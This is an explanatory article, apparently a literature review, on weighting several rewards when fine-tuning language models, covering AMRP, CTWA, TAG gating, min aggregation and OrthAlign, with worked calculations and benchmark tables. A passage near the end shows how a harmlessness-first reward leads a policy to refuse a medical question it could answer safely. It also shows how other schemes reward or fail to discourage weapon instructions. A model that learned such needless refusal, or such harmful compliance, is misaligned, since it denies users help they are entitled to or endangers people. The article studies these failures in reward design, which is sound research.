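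Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found the opposite problem with a Lagrangian method. They trained small Qwen models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On the two Qwen2.5 models, the Lagrangian method ended with the highest accuracy of the eight methods compared but neglected the other goals. Which reward the constraint protects, and at what level, seems to matter more than whether a constraint is used.

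### Weights that follow the training

Other methods adjust the weights without setting a floor. Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates each reward's weight from three signals:

- shortfall, which is high when the reward's average is below that of the other rewards
- volatility, which is high when the reward varies a lot relative to its average
- progress, which raises the weight when the reward has stalled or fallen

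AMRP multiplies the three and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. With μᵢ for the average of reward i, μ̄ for the average over all the rewards, σᵢ for the standard deviation and Δᵢ for the latest change in the average, the default priority of reward i is

softplus(5(μ̄ − μᵢ)) · (1 + σᵢ/μᵢ) · softplus(−5Δᵢ),

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive.

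In their equal-weight run, accuracy averaged 0.09 at step 40, while format and length averaged about 0.94 each. If we treat all three as 0/1 rewards and ignore recent progress, AMRP would give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.06 each. A wrong answer that satisfies format and length would then earn 0.13, instead of 2 under equal weights, and a correct answer that satisfies neither would earn 2.87 instead of 1.

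These are the averages over three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9% | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP scored 23 points higher than equal weights on accuracy, but about 25 points lower on each of format and length. Most of the accuracy gain came from avoiding a loss of accuracy during training, since the untrained model already scored 55.9%. Removing any one of the three signals lowered accuracy to 56–57%. Adding a permanent preference for accuracy to AMRP made almost no difference (60.2%).

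The results were less consistent elsewhere. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base scored 18.6% with AMRP and 15.9% with equal weights. On the ELI5 questions with citations, switching from equal weights to AMRP raised Llama-3.1-8B's correctness score from 14.8 to 65.3, but Qwen3-4B's only from 18.0 to 23.5. The small gain for DeepSeek-Math, the weaker mathematics model, may again be due to normalisation, because a weak model has many groups with no right answer.

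Lu and Jiang base their weights on a prediction of which rewards the next update will improve. For a small training step of size ε, they show that

change in average reward ≈ ε · Cov(reward, combined score).

The covariance between a reward and the combined score is positive if responses with a higher combined score also tend to have a higher value of that reward. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and each is rewarded for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One is correct but long and unclear, with rewards (1, 0, 0), and the other is wrong but concise and clear, with rewards (0, 1, 1). Their sums are 1 and 2, so the covariance of accuracy with the sum is −0.25 and the next update will lower accuracy. Any weight above 2 on accuracy makes the covariance positive.

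Their method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), estimates the covariance between each reward and how strongly training reinforces each response. If a reward's covariance is below a target, CTWA raises that reward's weight. In their experiments, CTWA balanced the three goals better than seven existing methods. Those methods struggled much more on the Qwen2.5 models than on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the choice of model also affects how badly goals interfere.

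Lu and Jiang treat the three goals as equally important and start them at equal weights. But they set the covariance target at 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for the other two, which in effect gave accuracy priority, and its weight then grew much faster. AMRP has no such setting by default and favours whichever reward is lagging.

In mathematics, the lagging reward happens to be the important one, but AMRP could do harm if applied to correctness and the reward for negative answers. If half the answers were right and 0.5% were negative, the same calculation would give the reward for negative answers a weight of about 1.96 and correctness a weight of about 0.04. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a case like this, and they note that the method can't determine whether a reward is valid.

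### Goals of equal standing

A developer may not know which goal should come first. This is not much of a problem for correctness and brevity, because hardly anyone wants short wrong answers. It is a much bigger problem for helpfulness and harmlessness, which Moskovitz and colleagues cite as rewards that can oppose each other. Li and colleagues say that TAG assumes one primary goal, and they leave for future work the cases where several goals, or none, deserve priority.

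Here is TAG with λ = 1 and each of the two goals as the primary one, next to min.

| Response | Harmlessness first | Helpfulness first | Min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless but unhelpful, such as a refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful but harmful | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a policy can safely answer a question about mixing two medicines 40% of the time, and its other attempts are helpful but dangerous. With harmlessness first, an attempt earns 0.4 on average and a refusal earns 0.5, so the policy learns to refuse a question it could have learned to answer well. With helpfulness first, an attempt earns 0.7 on average and a refusal earns 0, but this ordering also rewards instructions for making a weapon with 0.5 and a refusal to give them with 0. Min handles the medical question better than either ordering, since an attempt earns 0.4 on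 average and a refusal earns 0. But no response to the weapon request can satisfy both goals, so every response earns 0 under min and the policy has no reason to refuse.

The right priority thus depends on the request, but a single gate for the whole training set applies the same priority to every request. A developer could sort the prompts first and use harmlessness as the gate only where a helpful answer would be dangerous, but the sorting has to be reliable. Another option is to require a minimum average harmlessness. This avoids having to choose which goal takes priority for every prompt, but it allows a few very harmful responses if the rest are safe.

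Another approach is to keep both goals and try to stop training on one from undoing the other. *OrthAlign* does this by assigning the updates for different preferences to perpendicular directions in the model's parameter space. This could help a model that can be both helpful and harmless but keeps losing one quality while learning the other. It can't determine how the model should respond to the weapon request, where someone has to decide that refusing is the better answer.
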